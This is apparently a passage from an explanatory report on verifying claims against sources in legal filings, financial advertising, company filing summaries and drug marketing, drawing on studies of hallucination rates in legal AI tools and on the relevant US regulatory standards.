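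The judge gave the example of a man who walks into a room with a wet umbrella. The judge thought a lawyer may argue that it was raining but may not simply write "it was raining", because the man could have washed the umbrella. The appeals court disagreed and canceled the fine. It held that the wet umbrella is evidentiary support for rain, and that Rule 11 doesn't require lawyers to label their inferences or mention contrary evidence alongside them.

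"Evidentiary support" is a weaker standard than "supported" in a source check. A wet umbrella is some evidence of rain but doesn't prove it, so a strict check would mark "it was raining" as unsupported. The court noted that a lawyer with such evidence might not have enough to prove the point. A checker for court filings should separate claims that have some evidence from claims that have none, because only claims with no evidence break the rule.

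The magistrate judge's approach would still be a good one for the checker to follow. A lawyer who reviews a language model's draft needs to know which sentences rest on an inference, even if the final document doesn't have to show it. Each statement in Karl's list of disputed facts also came with a citation to the record, so readers could judge the inference for themselves. Codes of professional conduct, which the court treated as separate from Rule 11, may be stricter.

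*Rule 11*, on Justia, requires legal claims in a court filing to be "warranted by existing law" or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. If a filing breaks the rule, the court can penalize the lawyer, the law firm or the client. In a decision on FindLaw, an appeals court upheld a $10,000 sanction over a complaint that lacked a basis in fact.

### Right answers that cite the wrong case

A lawyer who asks a research tool a question needs a correct answer and a case that supports it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study from Stanford and Yale, scored the two separately. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions the tools were known to fail:

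- 80 were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams.
- 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or time.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 rested on a false premise, such as that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for somebody's solar panels.

They put the questions to three commercial tools that search legal databases before answering, and to GPT-4, which answered from memory. People with legal expertise then scored every answer by hand. If an answer was correct, they also scored its citations. The study illustrates the scores with made-up answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

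| Answer | Citation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded |
| Yes | None | Correct but ungrounded |
| Yes | *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded |
| No | Any | Incorrect |

A truth check that looks only at the answer would pass the one that cites *Miranda*, because what it says about the Constitution is correct. But it is wrong about the case, and if a lawyer copied it into a brief, opposing counsel could find the error by looking up the case.

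The study counts an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. "Incomplete" in the next table covers refusals and correct answers without citations.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About 17% |

GPT-4's hallucination rate was 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Searching a database clearly reduced hallucinations but didn't eliminate them. A fourth person independently scored 48 of the answers, and their scores matched the originals 85% of the time (a kappa of 0.77), which is good agreement for such complicated material.

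The headline rates combine false answers with true answers that had bad citations, so the 17% for Lexis+ AI doesn't show how many there were of each. "Grounded" here also requires that the source be applicable, so an answer that accurately reports a retrieved case from the wrong jurisdiction counts as misgrounded, although an ordinary source check would pass it.

LexisNexis used a much looser standard when it advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, since the claim was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion.

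These rates are too old to describe current products. The tests ran between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the flaws appear to be in older versions. The questions were also deliberately hard, so even in 2024 the rates weren't estimates for everyday research.

### What newer legal tests measure

The newer research doesn't show how much the same products have improved. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, and that each covers particular tools doing a particular task at one point in time. Still, two recent tests are directly relevant to checking whether a case supports a claim.

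Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do when the right legal authority isn't among their options. Each of the 5,314 test items is a passage from a court opinion that cites another case, with the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) removed. The model chooses the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from a different case, so the correct choice was "none of the listed holdings".

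When the right holding was not on the list, the six language models still chose one in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (the much older GPT-4o-mini) of items. Jev, one of the decision models described earlier, did so in only 30%, but it also chose "none" for 26% of the items where the right holding was on the list, compared with less than 8% for every language model. That tradeoff may be worthwhile, because an unnecessary "none" means one more search for a lawyer, while a wrong holding can end up in front of a judge. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved its wrong citations.

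All six were small or inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better. But the mistake is common in practice. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them (42%), somebody had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. Checking that each case exists would not have caught those citations.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested automated checkers on 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real appeal briefs in which the researchers had planted errors. The best checker, GPT-5 working as an agent that could search legal databases, found 84% of the bad citations, including 83% of those where a real case didn't support the claim. It found only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

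The agent's F1 score was 55%, which implies that only about 41% of its flags were correct. Some of the others may also have been right, since the agent found real mistakes in briefs written before language models were common. A lawyer using it would still spend much of the time checking good citations. The agent also took an average of 15 steps per excerpt.

When the person who files a document doesn't check it, the work falls to the opposing lawyers, the court's clerks and the judge. People who represent themselves are in the worst position, because many can't afford the necessary databases. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, describes CanLII, a free database that covers every Canadian jurisdiction. Canadian courts can therefore reasonably expect anyone to confirm that a case exists. However, CanLII doesn't allow automated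 agents to use it.

### Proof on demand in financial advertising

Investment advisers in the US follow a marketing rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), the SEC release that introduced the rule, deals separately with untrue statements, material statements of fact that an adviser can't substantiate, and misleading implications or inferences. Evans and Thornton of the Investment Company Institute, a fund trade association, explain that advisers need a reasonable basis for believing they will be able to substantiate the material facts in their advertisements.

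According to the law firm Troutman (2024), SEC examiners presume that an adviser had no reasonable basis for a claim if the adviser can't substantiate it when asked. Their examples of bad claims include advisers calling themselves "free of all conflicts" when they had conflicts, and errors about employees' education and experience.

An adviser might advertise that its analysts have an average of 15 years' experience. Even if the figure is correct, the adviser has a problem if an examiner asks for the records behind it and nobody kept them. Checking the claim against general truth wouldn't help, because the answer isn't on the web. Checking it against a source requires a file of evidence, with a document attached to each factual claim in the advertisement. The rule doesn't limit the adviser to one kind of document, so the adviser can calculate and draw conclusions from several, as long as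 the result is sound.

Checking for misleading inferences is harder to automate. A fund that opened last January could advertise that it has never had a losing year. Its records would support the claim, but a reader would probably assume a much longer history. A checker for advertisements therefore has to examine what readers will infer from a claim as well as the evidence for it.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, has a similar rule. Rule 2210 requires a firm's communications to be fair and balanced and to give a "sound basis for evaluating the facts" about an investment (FINRA, *Communications with the Public*). It prohibits false, exaggerated, promissory, unwarranted or misleading claims, and omitting material facts if that would make a message misleading (ThinkAdvisor, 2024).

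"Exaggerated" and "unwarranted" fit the earlier rule that a claim may not be stronger than its source. "Promissory" adds a further restriction, because no record of past returns can support a promise about future ones. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* also applies outside advertising campaigns. Its definitions include written messages to 25 or fewer retail investors, so it covers an email that a model drafts for one client. The client may already have lost money by the time the firm has to answer to FINRA for that email.

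### Figures that appear nowhere in the filing

Summaries of company filings are full of numbers that the filings don't contain. An invented chain of shops reports revenue of $120.0 million for 2023, $80.4 million for 2024 and $92.1 million for 2025. A model writes that revenue grew 14.6% in 2025. No search of the filing will find "14.6", but the figure follows from two numbers that are there:

(92.1 − 80.4) / 80.4 = 0.1455, or about 14.6%.

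This needs no outside knowledge, so even a strict check should pass it. Other claims about the same three numbers are less safe:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew 14.6% in 2025. | Supported | 11.7 / 80.4 |
| Revenue grew 12.7% in 2025. | Contradicted | Divides by the 2025 figure instead of the 2024 one |
| Revenue in 2025 was 23% below its 2023 level. | Supported | 27.9 / 120.0 |
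| Sales at existing shops grew 14.6%. | Unsupported | Some of the growth may come from new shops |
| Revenue will pass $100 million in 2026. | Unsupported | Assumes that growth will continue |

A language model can pick out the two inputs and the formula, but an ordinary program should do the division. The program can show its working, so the reader only needs to confirm that the inputs are correct. Relying on a model's verdict alone is riskier with numbers, as the detector of wrong amounts described earlier shows.

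Rounding limits how precise a derived figure can be. The chain gives its revenue to the nearest $0.1 million, so the true growth rate could be anywhere from 14.4% to 14.7%, which is too small a range to matter much. But if reported profit rises from $2.1 million to $2.2 million, the formula gives 4.8%, while the true rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. The program can calculate the lowest and highest possible values and flag the claim if they are far apart.

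The formula also gives misleading results when the starting figure is negative. If a company goes from a loss of $2 million to a profit of $1 million, the result is (1 − (−2)) / (−2), or −150%, which wrongly suggests a steep decline. The checker should reject any growth rate with a zero or negative base and ask for the two amounts instead. It should also distinguish percentages from percentage points. A profit margin that rises from 10% to 12% has gone up by 2 percentage points, or by 20%, so "up 2%" is ambiguous.

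A claim can be misleading even when its arithmetic is correct. "Revenue grew 14.6%" is supported, but revenue is still 23% below its level two years earlier. If a broker recommended the shares and mentioned only the growth, FINRA could well regard the omission as misleading. A simple safeguard for growth rates is to have the program show the reviewer the change over several periods, so the reviewer can decide whether the chosen period gives a fair picture.

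### What a drug's label does and doesn't allow

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it also approves the labeling, which covers who should take the drug, at what dose and with what risks. Companies often want to advertise facts that aren't in it. FDA (2018) explains, in guidance that isn't legally binding, how the agency judges such claims. The label isn't meant to contain everything known about a drug, so a claim can go beyond it and still be "consistent" with it. To be consistent, the claim has to meet three conditions:

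1. It doesn't concern a different disease or different patients, and it doesn't conflict with the label's dose, limits or directions.
2. Acting on it wouldn't increase the potential for harm compared with following the label.
3. The label's directions are enough for people to use the drug safely and effectively in the way the claim suggests.

The table uses examples from the guidance. The guidance uses wording no stronger than "could be" because the FDA decides each real case on its facts.

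| Label | Company's claim | Consistent with the label? |
|---|---|---|
| For severe asthma only | Information about treating mild asthma | No |
| Take twice a day, 12 hours apart | Take both doses together in the morning | No |
| For depression, with nothing about early effects | The drug shows an effect after two weeks | Could be |
| May cause nausea; take with or without food | Taking it with food might reduce nausea | Could be |
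| For long-term use, based on 24 weeks of data | The benefit lasts for over 18 months | Could be |

The asthma drug might help people with mild asthma, and a good trial might have shown this. The claim would still be inconsistent with the label, and the FDA could use it as evidence that the company was selling the drug for an unapproved purpose. A truth check would pass the claim, while a strict check against the label would reject it but would also reject the three claims a company may be allowed to make.

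Looking only for contradictions isn't enough either. In one example, two drugs treat arthritis in dogs. Drug A's label calls for a break before the dog starts another drug, because switching at once raises the risk of bad reactions. Drug B's label doesn't mention switching. If the company behind Drug B tells owners they can switch immediately, Drug B's label doesn't contradict the claim, but the claim fails because it could harm the dogs.

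Claims that go beyond a drug's label need their own evidence, which must be scientifically appropriate and statistically sound but doesn't have to meet the standard for approving a drug. For example, a trial might be designed to measure heart attacks and strokes as one combined result. If it is too small to measure each separately, the company can't advertise a proven effect on strokes. It can describe the stroke results without implying that they are conclusive, and explain that they may be due to chance.

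A caveat isn't enough when an advertisement claims a proven effect. According to the FDA, disclosing a study's limitations doesn't correct the misleading message if the study is inadequate to support it. Labeling an inference works in a doctor's draft note because the doctor will review it, but readers of an advertisement remember the stronger statement.

The company could face enforcement action, and patients could be harmed. European law has a similar rule. In 2011, in a case about Novo Nordisk's advertising in Estonia, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that advertisements to doctors may not conflict with a medicine's official summary of characteristics. They may add claims that confirm or clarify the summary, if those claims are compatible with it and don't distort it.

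A checker for drug marketing should start with the label and reject any claim about a disease, patient group or dose that the label doesn't cover. It can then compare the remaining claims with the studies the company cites. A person should decide whether a claim could increase harm, because that is a medical judgment.

### Faithful to a source that is out of date

All of this assumes that the checker has the right version of the source. An accurate summary of a repealed law or an outdated leaflet passes a source check, and a citation makes it look more trustworthy.

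Legal databases contain a lot of old law because overruled decisions stay in them. One Lexis+ AI answer in the Stanford study relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court had overturned. But the answer repeated that decision's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an abortion case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. LexisNexis's system for tracking whether cases are still good law showed a positive symbol next to *Reynolds*. Such symbols apply to a whole case, so they can't guarantee that every statement of law in it is still valid.

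In the preprint of the study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) also report that Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land as current law, citing the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. A checker that read only the paragraph describing the ban would have passed the answer. Relying on authority that had been overruled, or that came from the wrong court, jurisdiction or statute, contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 23% of Westlaw's.

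Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that it added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a warning flag. If so, it omitted citations for the claims a lawyer most needed to check. A system that finds a warning flag should show it beside the claim or withdraw the claim.

A law can also be current but not apply to the case at hand. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, imagine a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a model whether the appeal deadline is 30 days. The model's answer is yes, with a citation to a real rule that gives 30 days, but the next part of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who asked on day 40 might give up an appeal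 that was still possible.

One proposed scheme records the jurisdiction, date and type of case alongside each claim, and labels a source "out of scope" if it doesn't apply. Another label, "inferential" support, covers claims that follow from the source through a stated legal step, such as a definition or an exception. The scheme was tried on only 18 answers, all written by the researchers who proposed it, so it remains a proposal. But "out of scope" is a useful addition to a source check, because the remedy is to replace the source rather than rewrite the claim to match it.

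Outdated company filings are harder to spot. Suppose the chain of shops first reported revenue of $82.0 million for 2024 and later corrected it to $80.4 million. A model that takes the 2024 figure from the old filing will calculate growth of 12.3% instead of 14.6%, even though both inputs come from genuine filings and the division is right.

Regulators have had to decide how current a source must be. In the SEC's *Marketing Compliance* FAQ, staff accept that advisers can't calculate their one-, five- and ten-year returns the moment a year ends, and let them use recent interim figures for a reasonable period, generally no more than a month. The FDA lets companies distribute certain safety changes to a label after it receives them but before it approves them, and treats promotional claims that reflect those changes as consistent with the label. So the last approved label isn't always the right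 one to check a claim against.

Whoever maintains the sources should record when each version took effect, where it applies and what has replaced it. The checker can then choose the right version before checking any claim. This may be an older version, since a dispute over a 2019 contract may depend on the law as it stood in 2019. If the checker can't determine which version applies, it should report that instead of returning "supported".

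The table compares the standards. The row on company filings is a suggested rule for summaries, and the other rows follow the American rules and guidance described above.

| Field | Permitted source | Inference allowed | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in a court filing | Evidence the lawyer has, or expects to find if the filing makes that clear | Yes, even if other explanations are possible | A serious accusation with no evidence |
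| Law in a court filing | Law that applies to the court, the date and the type of case | Yes, including nonfrivolous arguments for changing the law | A real case that doesn't support the point, or no longer does |
| Investment adviser's advertisement | Any evidence the adviser can produce on demand | Yes, if the adviser can substantiate the result and it doesn't mislead | A material claim that nobody can substantiate |
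| Broker's message to a client | A sound factual basis, with no material omissions | Yes, but no exaggeration or promises | A promise or omission that leads the client into a bad investment |
| Summary of a company filing | The current version of the filing for each period | Arithmetic, but not forecasts or causes | A wrong or superseded figure that investors act on |
| Drug marketing | The label for diseases, patients and doses; sound studies for other claims | Only within the approved use, and no further than the studies allow | A use or dose that harms patients |
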